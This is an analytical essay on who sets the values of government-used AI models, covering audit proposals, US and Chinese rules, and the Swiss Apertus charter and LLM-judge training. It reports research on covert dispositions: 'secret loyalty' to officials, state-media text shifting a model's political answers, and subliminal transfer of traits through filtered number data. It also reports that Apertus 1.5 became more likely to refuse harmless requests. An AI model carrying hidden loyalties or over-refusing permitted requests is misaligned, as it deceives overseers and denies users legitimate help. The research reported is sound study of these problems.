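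The two researchers acknowledge the plan's weaknesses. It rewards similarity to the public, so when the public is wrong, a model that shares the error scores better than one that gets the answer right. The shared record should remove some factual errors, but it will not remove all of them, and it creates a different problem in specialised fields. Few people have settled views on how much capital a regional bank should hold, for example, so a panel asked about this will tend to follow whichever expert framing it finds most persuasive. The score then measures agreement with the committee as much as with the public.

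A second worry is that developers will train their models specifically to score well on the test. Once a high score helps to win contracts, they have a reason to imitate the public's reasoning at the expense of better reasoning. Sealing the cases prevents a developer from memorising them, but the developer could still convene its own panels and teach a model to sound like them. One reader who replied on AI Frontiers, where the proposal appeared, thought its success would depend on whether the commission could keep ahead of the developers. The cases are also harder to keep secret when a model runs only on its maker's servers, because the commission would have to send them there.

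Frazier and Reddie accept that Americans have no single view for a model to match on abortion, firearms, immigration and the running of elections. On these topics, they would stop scoring the model's distance from the middle and instead ask whether it presents the competing lines of reasoning fairly. This test is close to Overton pluralism, and a model could pass it without agreeing with any panel about anything.

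They also worry that if the commission picks the model whose reasoning is closest to the public's, and officials adopt that reasoning, policy proposals will become too alike. This risk depends largely on how the scores are used. One part of the proposal gives the closest match a significant preference in procurement. Another part uses the scores more narrowly, to show officials and the public where a model departs from public reasoning so that they can judge whether law or expertise justifies the departure. The narrower use seems better because it gives developers less reason to optimize for the score and lets an official choose a model whose answers differ from the panel's and explain why.

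### What needs domestic construction?

Frazier and Reddie designed their test for models that governments buy. A country can draw a panel by lot, write down what its statutes require and test a model from anywhere on the sealed cases. A claimant who received unlawful advice can sue the benefits office no matter who trained the model that gave it. So the neighbouring country can also use its public, laws and courts to check a model it didn't build. Whether it can access and revise the model depends on its arrangement with the developer.

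| Arrangement | Repeating a test on a fixed copy | Inspecting the training data | Changing the model's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model rented as a service | Only while the supplier keeps that version running | Only if the supplier agrees | Through the system prompt, and whatever else the supplier allows |
| Foreign open-weight model, data undisclosed | Yes | No | Through further training |
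| Foreign model with open weights and data | Yes | Yes, and outsiders can too | Through further training, or by starting again |
| State-built model with secret files | Yes, for officials | Yes, for officials | At any stage |

For finding out what went into a model, openness matters more than the builder's nationality. The makers of Apertus in Switzerland and of OLMo at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are open about their work, including the data. A researcher in Kenya can examine either model about as well as one in Zurich. Retraining Apertus from scratch would be expensive, though, since Sanders and Schneier estimate that its computing cost between 36 and 100 million dollars.

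Singapore's SEA-LION models have become harder to check, even though the project is still Singapore's own. The team trained the earliest versions from scratch on permissively licensed text. More recent ones are mostly tuned versions of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, which do not disclose their training data. Sanders and Schneier reported in February 2026 that a forthcoming version would be based on Apertus. That version would be easier to check because Apertus's Swiss developers chose to disclose its training data.

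Having the developers at home doesn't guarantee that anyone will check their models, either. The United States has more leading AI companies than any other country, yet the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies must request at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. In the contracts that the Federation of American Scientists studied, 5.3 percent of provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Government buyers set these terms and could change them.

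Under the memo, an agency that develops its own model should document how it pre-trained and trained the model, whereas asking a supplier about training is optional. Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that a public developer can learn more about how a model was made than an ordinary customer can. Public development is less certain to bring political oversight. Voters have less control over Apertus than over a public water company, because the public institutions behind it, by their own account, keep the project largely independent of Swiss politics. They say its scientists do not want to be obliged to take political input.

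Building a model at home gives the state more power to compel its developer to cooperate with an audit. A foreign company can refuse an auditor's demands and give up the market, but a domestic laboratory cannot easily leave. If the state owns the laboratory, it needs no new law to open the files. This power matters most where developers will not open their files voluntarily, as is the case with most of the leading companies, but it helps only if the state wants to know what an audit would find.

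### When the state examines its own model

A government that builds and pays for a model and also judges its values is checking its own work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made this objection several times. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), its economist Jeremy Nighohossian points out that designers must decide which sources to trust, which values to include and how to settle trade-offs. Nighohossian expects these decisions to depend on who is in power if the government runs the model, so an election might change whether the model gives more weight to the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times.

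Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, argues more broadly that the entanglement of government and industry is itself the most imminent source of misalignment. On this view, subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships favour a few large firms and replace market discipline with political aims. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* argues, "A government that finances AI will inevitably seek to shape AI." It adds that much of this shaping happens through grants, guidance and conditions of purchase that never appear as formal regulations.

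"Inevitably" is too strong for the evidence offered, which comes from the history of regulation and subsidy, not from tests of any model. The objection also applies more widely than its proponents may want. Nighohossian thinks government should certainly use AI tools, but officials choosing among private models would face the same temptation to prefer one that flatters them.

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells US federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, they should be nonpartisan and not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *Preventing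 Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, cites real failures, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

But the order's description of DEI includes both the suppression of facts about race and sex, which hardly anyone would defend, and the "incorporation" of concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how far systemic racism exists and what it explains, so listing the concept as part of a dogma takes a side before any test begins. A later president could keep the word "neutrality" and define it with a different list.

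The rules are milder than the order's title suggests. Developers may build in partisan judgements if the user asked for them or can readily see them, and suppliers may comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and their own evaluations. When the Office of Management and Budget restated the neutrality principle in its December 2025 memo, it left out the words about DEI. Still, an agency can terminate the contract of a supplier that refuses to correct violations and charge it for removing the model. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter from May, explains that agencies must put both principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

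Nobody has settled how much bias is too much. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of cases. The order sets no score at which a model becomes unacceptable, so the officials who apply it have a good deal of discretion.

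A state-built model could be more exposed to this sort of pressure than a purchased one. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers much of what private developers write in their models' charters. The government may decline to buy a model whose charter it dislikes, but it would struggle to force the company to rewrite it. If a federal agency wrote the charter, there would be no private author to protect, and a new administration could order a new text.

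### China's test

China has gone much further in writing official values into rules for AI. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those run by private companies. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the official statement of national values, and to take measures against discrimination. It also prohibits various kinds of content, including content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred or is obscene. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors.

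*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turns these requirements into a test. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 risks, starting with violations of socialist values, then discrimination, commercial offences and breaches of other people's rights. Developers may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The suggested test of the finished model uses at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

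A developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question. The method calls for at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and the model must answer without harming the national image. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard. Its American translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the competition among Chinese developers. In April 2026, however, the internet regulator began a four-month enforcement campaign that included checks on models' registration, safety reviews and training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

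China has nearly everything supporters ask of a home audit: one legal order, compulsory access to information about the training, a published test with a pass mark, and a duty to correct the model. These make models easy for the government to check, but the test compares answers with the state's list of risks, not with the views of a sample of citizens. Many Chinese people no doubt share the objections to ethnic hatred or the theft of personal data, but the test doesn't measure whether they also want a model that protects the nation's image. People who disagree have reason to be careful about saying so in a survey. Inspectors must also keep the commercial and state secrets they learn, so outsiders, including the citizens the models serve, can't easily repeat their work.

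### Keeping the examiner independent

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the evaluator must sit outside the executive branch, because the American executive has both the means and the motive to give models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular official instead of the law. The commission Frazier and Reddie propose would not meet that requirement, because they would house it in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. They rely instead on rules borrowed from the US Sentencing Commission: no party may hold more than a bare majority of seats, members serve staggered six-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. These rules slow down a takeover of the commission, but they offer less protection in a country whose courts will not enforce them.

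A panel drawn by lot is harder to rig than an appointed one. Each round of testing draws a new panel, so a governing party can expect about the same share of supporters on it as in the population. A government that wanted to influence the results would instead target the committee, which chooses the cases and writes the record that the panel reads. Publishing the cases and the record after each round would let critics see what the committee had left out, but the next round would then need new cases. Drawing lots also doesn't correct for assumptions that the whole population shares with the model.

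A published charter makes political changes easier to spot. If a new government deleted an instruction for the benefits adviser to mention every entitlement, anyone could find the change by comparing the two versions. McMullan and Frazier think American law would probably allow a requirement that developers publish their charters, and note that only Anthropic and OpenAI currently publish stand-alone ones. But a charter records only what its writers say they intend, so it would not reveal a secret loyalty. To look for one, the examiner would still need the training files and the freedom to test the model.

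People can check a model against its rivals without an official examiner. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, whom McMullan and Frazier cite, propose many different charters that share a small core, which might require models to obey the law, be honest, accept correction and not cause mass destruction. Governments could regulate the core and leave the rest to others. Variety is useful inside government too. Carvão and Adler, in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and whether anyone validated it. A court could use this record to put the same case to a different model and see whether the answer changes.

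The woman asking about her father could do something similar at home. She cannot choose another benefits office, but she could paste the official adviser's reply into a competing chatbot and ask what it left out. If the chatbot mentions the home help that the adviser omitted, she has grounds for a complaint, whichever country built either of them. This works only where people are allowed to use the competitor. Article 20 of China's Interim Measures lets the authorities take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, and people cannot use a blocked service for comparison.

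## What did Switzerland do when it tried?

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus, an open model that outsiders can inspect, including its training data. They also published the charter behind its values, a survey about that charter and the instructions they gave the judge model, so readers can follow every step from a country's stated values to a finished model. According to USI's *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss Confederation funded and supported the work, and the stated goal is reliable AI for citizens, businesses and public institutions.

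The developers argue for Apertus much as supporters of national models generally do. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, wants Switzerland to stop leaving AI to foreign companies because "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals" (Schlag, 2026, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*). In an earlier version of the talk, Schlag complained of "models aligned to foreign interests". By that standard, it matters a good deal who decided Apertus's values. The charter is Swiss, but the developers used foreign models for much of the work of applying it.

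### What Apertus learned from

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project's technical report, describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team pre-trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text is in languages other than English, a far larger share than in the training data for GPT-3 or Llama 3. All the text came from openly available sources, mainly collections of web pages. If a site's owner had told AI crawlers to stay away by January 2025, the team removed that site's pages from older collections too. Schlag says this removed 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest.

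This mixture is unusually multilingual but not especially Swiss. Most of Switzerland's people speak German, French or Italian, and most web pages in those languages come from larger neighboring countries. An appendix to the report lists possible Swiss sources that the team had not used in pre-training.

The team added more Swiss material during fine-tuning, which used about four million example conversations. About 46,000 were in Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers, and 6,179 were in Swiss German dialects. Only 226 dealt with the charter. Most of the conversations came from existing international collections, including 1.3 million from one called SmolTalk2. Other models had generated some of the examples, so the team searched them for names like "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and removed the matches, partly to keep Apertus from misstating where it came from.

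The team also wrote 9,167 multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of Switzerland's geography, history, politics, social life and insurance rules. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the updated version, the larger model scored 69.8 percent. Google's Gemma 4, with less than half as many weights, scored 77.8 percent. The test doesn't measure whether a model shares Swiss values, but the result weakens the assumption that a home-built model will be the most accurate about its own country.

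### Sorting the questions

For the scoring stage of post-training, the Swiss team divided its prompts into ordinary and controversial ones. The team reasoned that ready-made reward models can recognise a correct or helpful answer but generally ignore the values of a particular population. It would therefore use a ready-made reward model to score answers to the ordinary prompts and the charter to score answers to the controversial ones.

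The team sorted the questions with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its instructions included a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 means the question has an objective answer whatever one's ideology ("What is the capital of France?") and 3 means ideology would shape the core of the answer ("What is the most ethical approach to addressing income inequality?"). Social roles and family structures are among the signs of a controversial question. So if the woman with the ailing father asked Apertus whether her brother was right, her question would probably count as controversial, while a question about how to apply for home help would probably count as ordinary. Her actual message asked both, so it could have been put in either category.

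The team then added prompts from two other collections. One was PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to chatbots about values and contested subjects. The team ended up with 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

To check the sorting, volunteers from the two universities labelled 800 items, and Qwen3-32B's labels matched theirs 73 percent of the time. Two volunteers agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time, and all of them agreed on just over half of the items, so there may be no sharp line between controversial and ordinary prompts. Sorting errors still matter, because the charter had no direct influence on the reward for a controversial prompt that was sorted as ordinary. That reward came from Skywork-Reward, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million pairs of answers that nobody had chosen with Switzerland in mind. The sorting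 instructions are also debatable, since they give the main causes of inflation as an example of a question on which people of different worldviews will broadly agree, and politicians often disagree about those causes.

### The Swiss AI Charter

The project team wrote the Swiss AI Charter to guide the model on controversial subjects. It is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. The team says it drew on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. It also surveyed Swiss residents about the articles. The last two columns of the table show the percentage who thought a chatbot should "always" or "definitely" follow the article and, excluding neutral answers, the percentage who agreed at all.

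| Article | In brief | Always | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Accurate, complete and useful answers | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | Evidence, visible reasoning, admitted uncertainty | 87.1 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | Courtesy across cultures, no taking sides too soon | 70.3 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing harm | Human safety first, refusal of harmful requests | 91.3 | 98.9 |
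| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Open trade-offs, the least invasive option | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional boundaries | Background information, no licensed advice | 61.8 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | Consensus, local solutions, gradual change | 61.0 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and boundaries | Independent judgement, privacy, no paternalism | 72.6 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation | Effects on later generations | 59.5 | 93.6 |
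| 10. Human agency | Humans keep control | 70.2 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | Honesty about being an AI | 66.1 | 95.8 |

Most of this would suit a chatbot anywhere. The first clause calls for answers that are "helpful, harmless, and honest", a phrase Anthropic's researchers had already popularised. Most of what is distinctly Swiss is in Article 7, under which the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, local and decentralised solutions to central ones, and careful steps to "abrupt or radical shifts". These are political commitments, so a citizen who thinks the country needs a radical shift will get less support from the model than one who doesn't.

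For a question like the woman's, the charter sets out how the model should reply without prescribing a view of family duty. The model should acknowledge that her father's needs and her job conflict (Article 5), treat more than one view of the family as legitimate (Article 3) and leave the decision to her (Articles 8 and 10). That is a reasonable approach to a question on which the public disagrees. Article 6 is more of a problem because, in fields like law, it has the model offer background knowledge instead of advice on a specific case. A benefits adviser that followed this strictly might not tell her what her father can claim.

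### What the survey can support

The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each respondent read the full text of all 11 articles in random order and rated how far AI chatbots should follow each one, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues found average agreement of 97.3 percent, leaving out neutral answers. The lowest figure was 92.6 percent, for Article 6. They conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

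The 11 agreement rates in the report average 96.4 percent, not 97.3. Several of its results are 0.5 percent, which is less than one person out of 163, so they seem to come from a larger group of about 185. Neither discrepancy would change the conclusion.

The sample is a bigger problem because it was not random. People who sign up for paid studies may well be younger, better educated and more comfortable with chatbots than the average resident. According to the report, about 88 percent of respondents passed an attention check and counted towards the results, which leaves some 143 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a question that split the public evenly, and about three at agreement as high as this, but those margins don't account for differences between the people who signed up and the general public.

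Even a perfect sample could not show whether the values are particular to Switzerland, because the team did not ask people in any other country the same questions. Most Belgians or Brazilians would probably also want clear, accurate and courteous answers. The near-unanimous agreement may simply mean that the articles say little that anyone would object to.

A second task in the survey, ranking the articles by importance, gives a better hint. The Swiss residents surveyed ranked Article 2, on facts and reasoning, first by a wide margin, and Articles 4 and 10 also ranked high. Article 7, the most recognisably Swiss, was among the three ranked lowest and had the second-smallest share of "always" answers. Nearly 95 percent of those with an opinion agreed with Article 7, but respondents cared more about the parts that a developer in any country might have written.

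Respondents also had to rate each article as a whole. Someone who liked consensus but wanted faster political change could give only one rating to all eight clauses of Article 7. Respondents saw no sample answers, so the survey can't show whether they would have liked a model's answers based on the principles they approved. Unlike participants in Collective Constitutional AI, they also couldn't propose their own rules.

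### From a charter to a changed model

The next step was to apply the charter to tens of thousands of prompts. Five outside models, two from Meta and three from Alibaba, wrote answers, often playing one of many invented characters so that the answers would reflect different outlooks. One character was based on the charter. Apertus, which had already been fine-tuned, wrote ten more answers to each prompt.

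Qwen3-32B, which had sorted the prompts, also served as the judge. The team gave it the full charter, the question and one answer, and instructed it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 by the charter's principles. The instructions ended: "Don't think or explain. Answer with only the number." The score was the average of all nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge assigned 60 percent to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the score was 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers to each prompt in pairs to rank them more precisely.

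A raw score means little by itself, since a judge may be more generous on one question than on another. The team therefore turned it into a quantile reward, the share of Apertus's own ten answers to the same question that a given answer equals or beats. Suppose the ten answers to the woman's question score 4.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.2, 5.8, 6.1, 6.4, 6.7, 7.0 and 7.3. A new answer that scores 6.5 beats seven of them, so its quantile reward is 0.7. An answer that scores 7.8 beats all ten and gets 1.0.

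Training then makes answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less probable, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much. The strength of the penalty determines the threshold above which a reward makes an answer more probable. At the average strength that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report, the threshold is about 0.9 according to their formula. Training would therefore make the answer with a reward of 1.0 more probable and the answer with 0.7 less probable, even though the latter is better than most of what Apertus had produced.

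The method is efficient because the team can collect all the answers and scores in advance. But the reward is relative. An answer scores 1.0 if the judge preferred it to ten earlier attempts, even if it doesn't follow the charter well. If all ten attempts strongly favour the brother, an answer that favours him slightly less can still score 1.0.

### How far to trust the judge

The results depend on whether Qwen3-32B could tell a reply that follows the charter from one that doesn't. To check its scoring, the team had the same model add flaws to a good answer one at a time, then looked at whether the scores fell as the answer got worse. The scores did this well enough for the team to go ahead, and pairwise comparisons were slightly more reliable than single scores.

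The flaws, however, were errors such as wrong dates, contradictions, typing errors and missing conclusions. The model that planted them was told to make each one "hard to miss" and to lower the quality of the response rather than merely change its content. A judge could pass this test without understanding Article 7. It would be harder to judge between two fluent, accurate replies to the woman when one assumes, without saying so, that daughters do the caring. The check didn't cover cases like that. And because the same model planted the flaws and looked for them, the check could have missed any kind of flaw that model tends to overlook.

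The team used Qwen3-32B to sort the prompts, write some of the answers and grade all the answers to the controversial prompts, including its own. Schlag says the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback". People in Switzerland wrote the charter, labelled 800 items and answered a survey, but they did not grade the answers that Apertus learned from.

None of this shows that Apertus has absorbed Chinese official opinion. The judge was given the charter, and many of its clauses leave little room for national interpretation, but others leave a lot. Under Article 3, for instance, the model should avoid taking sides too soon, so its score on the status of Taiwan depends on what the judge counts as taking a side. The team numbered the clauses so that the judge could tie its ratings to the text, but the judge gave only a score, so nobody can check which clause it applied.

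Outsiders can make these criticisms only because the team named its judge, printed its prompts and published its survey results, including the inconsistent ones. With a closed model, they would have had only a charter and an assurance. A sceptical auditor could also run the published instructions through a different judge to see which answers change rank.

The openness has gaps, though. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, grades the public summary of the newer version's training data C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, mainly because the summary mentions web crawlers but doesn't explain how the developers used them. The grades apply only to this summary, a short regulatory document, and the developers publish the training datasets separately.

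### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The same institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. They trained it with a new method and a new judge, Qwen3.6-27B, also from Alibaba. The team no longer divides the prompts into ordinary and controversial ones. In the first of two steps, the judge scores answers to all kinds of prompts for general quality. In the second, Apertus answers a prompt, and the judge reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The software adds this advice to the prompt and measures how much it changes the probability of each token in the original answer. Training then moves the model towards the new probabilities when the prompt doesn't include the advice.

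The team also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. This home-built judge worked better for the charter than the Qwen judge, with a win rate of 73.2 percent against 67.4 percent, but it lowered performance in mathematics by roughly 3 percent. The team chose Qwen, which is understandable for a general-purpose model, but it meant accepting weaker results on the charter for better mathematics.

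Version 1.5 also comes with a benchmark for charter alignment, a first step toward testing whether the model follows the charter. Xu and colleagues report that training on the charter raised the smaller model's score by 9.9 points. But the previous step, in which the judge rated the smaller model's answers only for helpfulness, had already raised it by 22.5 points. The score must therefore largely reflect general good behaviour. That fits the survey, in which people valued the general articles most.

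The larger model was released without the charter step because the step at first seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. The team later traced the problem to a configuration error. With the error fixed, the step improved charter alignment by only 2.4 percent.

For the charter step, the team used 8,354 prompts about safety because these worked better than more varied collections such as PRISM. They suit Article 4, on preventing harm, but probably teach the model less about consensus or local decision-making. During these last stages, both sizes of the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In a benefits office, the model could refuse to answer a carer who asks about doses of a strong painkiller.

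The charter is now called the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the release note of the organisation that offers the model internationally. Whatever the reason, the new name suits a text that is mostly not about Switzerland. The content appears to be the same, since Xu and colleagues still refer readers to the 2025 report for it, and the system prompt that LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* supplies with the new model summarises it in almost the same words as the old prompt.

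In 2025 the developers said that they planned to open the charter to revision through a "democratized process" involving other institutions, communities and stakeholders. There is no sign that this has happened. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the update takes in feedback from the first release, but the improvements that the announcement goes on to describe are technical ones, such as understanding images and following instructions. In May 2026 Schlag was still presenting the charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave", where "our" meant the developers'. The next major version, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

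## How do hidden assumptions get into a model?

A hidden assumption can't be published the way the Apertus team published its charter and its judge's instructions, because nobody has written it down. Finding one requires knowing which stages of building a model could have introduced it.

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gives the best-known answer for computer programs in general. It distinguishes three kinds of bias by their origin. Pre-existing bias comes from the institutions, practices and attitudes of the society around the program. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from the ways designers force human affairs into a form a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers planned for.

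The invented country's benefits adviser could have all of them. It might learn from its training texts that daughters look after old people, an assumption much of the society shares. Its replies might have to fit on a phone screen, so it lists only three options and leaves out home help, the fourth. And if the office designed it for people who grew up with the benefits system, it might not explain the basics, which would do little harm until refugees started using it.

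Friedman and Nissenbaum counted a program as biased only if it systematically treats some people unfairly. Hidden assumptions are a wider category, since an unstated standard may be fair. Even a fair one is a problem for supporters of national models, because citizens can't approve or reject a standard they have never seen.

### Which texts exist, and which survive

A model learns only from text that somebody wrote, that a crawler could reach, and that passed the developers' filters. Some people's views are missing because they were never written down. A woman who washes and feeds her father all day has less time to write about it than a columnist with opinions about the family, and much of what people think about the subject is only ever spoken. Other text is written but left out of the training data, because many newspapers charge for access and site owners can tell AI crawlers to keep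 away. Apertus's developers honoured such requests even for older collections, which probably removed more professional publishing than hobby pages.

Governments, on the other hand, often give their text away. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for long passages that matched Chinese state media. Their state media sample contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 more from an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64 percent of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from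 known government or news sites, so a developer who tried to remove state media by blocking its web addresses would miss most of it.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They continued pre-training Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, or random Chinese web pages. Every version then went through the same ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two collections shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 random pages answered that it was, while the version trained on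 the same number of scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

This is good evidence that text can carry a political outlook into a model and that ordinary post-training may not remove it. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, where scripted articles make up a tiny part of a much larger dataset and appear much earlier in training. Waight and colleagues had only indirect evidence of that. Commercial models gave answers more favourable to China's institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, prompts in a country's own language tended to produce answers more favourable to its government where the press was less free. Other differences between those countries could explain part of the pattern.

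The finding is a problem for Jensen Huang's idea that a country's data codifies its culture. If a government controls the press and then trains a model on the nation's text, the model will reproduce much of the government's own writing, and the government may mistake this for its citizens' views.

Omissions are harder to trace than propaganda, because nobody can search a collection for articles that censors deleted or that writers were afraid to write. Smaller gaps can have the same effect without any censorship. If hardly anyone writes about sons who look after their fathers, the benefits adviser may never mention that the brother could do some of the caring himself. Every sentence of its reply could be accurate, so a reader would have to notice what was missing.

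### Local words, foreign content

Tests of Arabic models suggest that training a model on text in the national language protects it from foreign assumptions less than one would hope.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected Arabic Twitter posts that only made sense with an Arab name, dish or place in them, and blanked that word out. In one post, someone boasts of their Arab cooking and says what they made today. The researchers then paired Arab words with Western ones and calculated the percentage of pairs in which a model gave the Western word a higher probability of filling the gap. This should be close to zero, since only Arab words fit, but for most of the models it was between 40 and 60 percent. Models trained only on Arabic text generally had lower percentages than multilingual ones, but theirs were still high.

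To find out why, the team looked at six collections of Arabic text that developers commonly use. It trained a very simple model on each, just by counting which words follow which, and gave these models the same test. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western of the six, followed by international news and general web pages. Local news and tweets were the least Western. This is because many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and many web pages may be machine translations from English. But developers tend to consider Wikipedia some of the best text available, so a national team that filters for quality by favoring encyclopedia-like text could make its model more foreign.

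These results concern food, names and places, so a model could complete the sentence about cooking correctly and still reflect a foreign view of what children owe their parents. The link to the training text is also inferred, because Naous and colleagues did not retrain a large model without Wikipedia to see whether its score improved.

Two members of the team, Naous and Xu, later found a cause that has little to do with the content of the texts. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), they gave models the same passages in Arabic and in English and asked them to pick out the place, dish or person mentioned. In English, Llama 3.3 found Arab places 98.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as Western ones. In Arabic, it found 95.6 percent of the Western places but only 80.7 percent of the Arab ones.

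Many Arabic names double as ordinary words. *Makloube* is a popular dish, but the word also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning. The models did worst with Arab names that were either very rare in web text (fewer than ten appearances) or extremely common (more than a million). Many of the very common ones had several meanings. The tokenizer contributed to the problem because it turns a frequent word into a single token regardless of its meaning in context. Larger Arabic vocabularies made this worse, which should worry national developers, who often enlarge the vocabulary for their own language to make the model cheaper to run. This is technical bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, and a team could introduce it even with no foreign text in its training data.

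Models also miss differences between countries that share a language. In the 2026 version of *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, naming the country in many of the prompts. When they asked in Arabic, all 14 Arabic-speaking countries got identical answers to 66.5 percent of the questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. In the surveys themselves, people's answers differ between these countries. A Moroccan ministry that trained a model on Arabic text from the whole web could end up with one that reflects a generic Arab public instead of Moroccans.

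### Borrowed weights and borrowed text

A team that starts from foreign weights inherits the results of all these choices. AceGPT, an early Arabic model, was Meta's Llama 2 trained further on Arabic instructions written to suit local users. An assumption that was unremarkable in the original setting, such as that adults live apart from their parents, can become what Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called an emergent bias when the model is used in a country where many don't.

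Synthetic data is a less obvious way for a model to inherit another model's assumptions. When another model writes the example answers, they carry its habits of tone and emphasis as well as facts. Experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on how much a team achieves by reading the examples and removing the ones it dislikes.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same weights as the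 teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. When the researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

One of several proposed explanations is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so that whatever makes "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable. Training the student model on those numbers would then make "owl" more probable too.

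The effect depends heavily on the circumstances:

- **Starting weights.** It is strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. Transfer between different models does occur with number lists, but it is weak.
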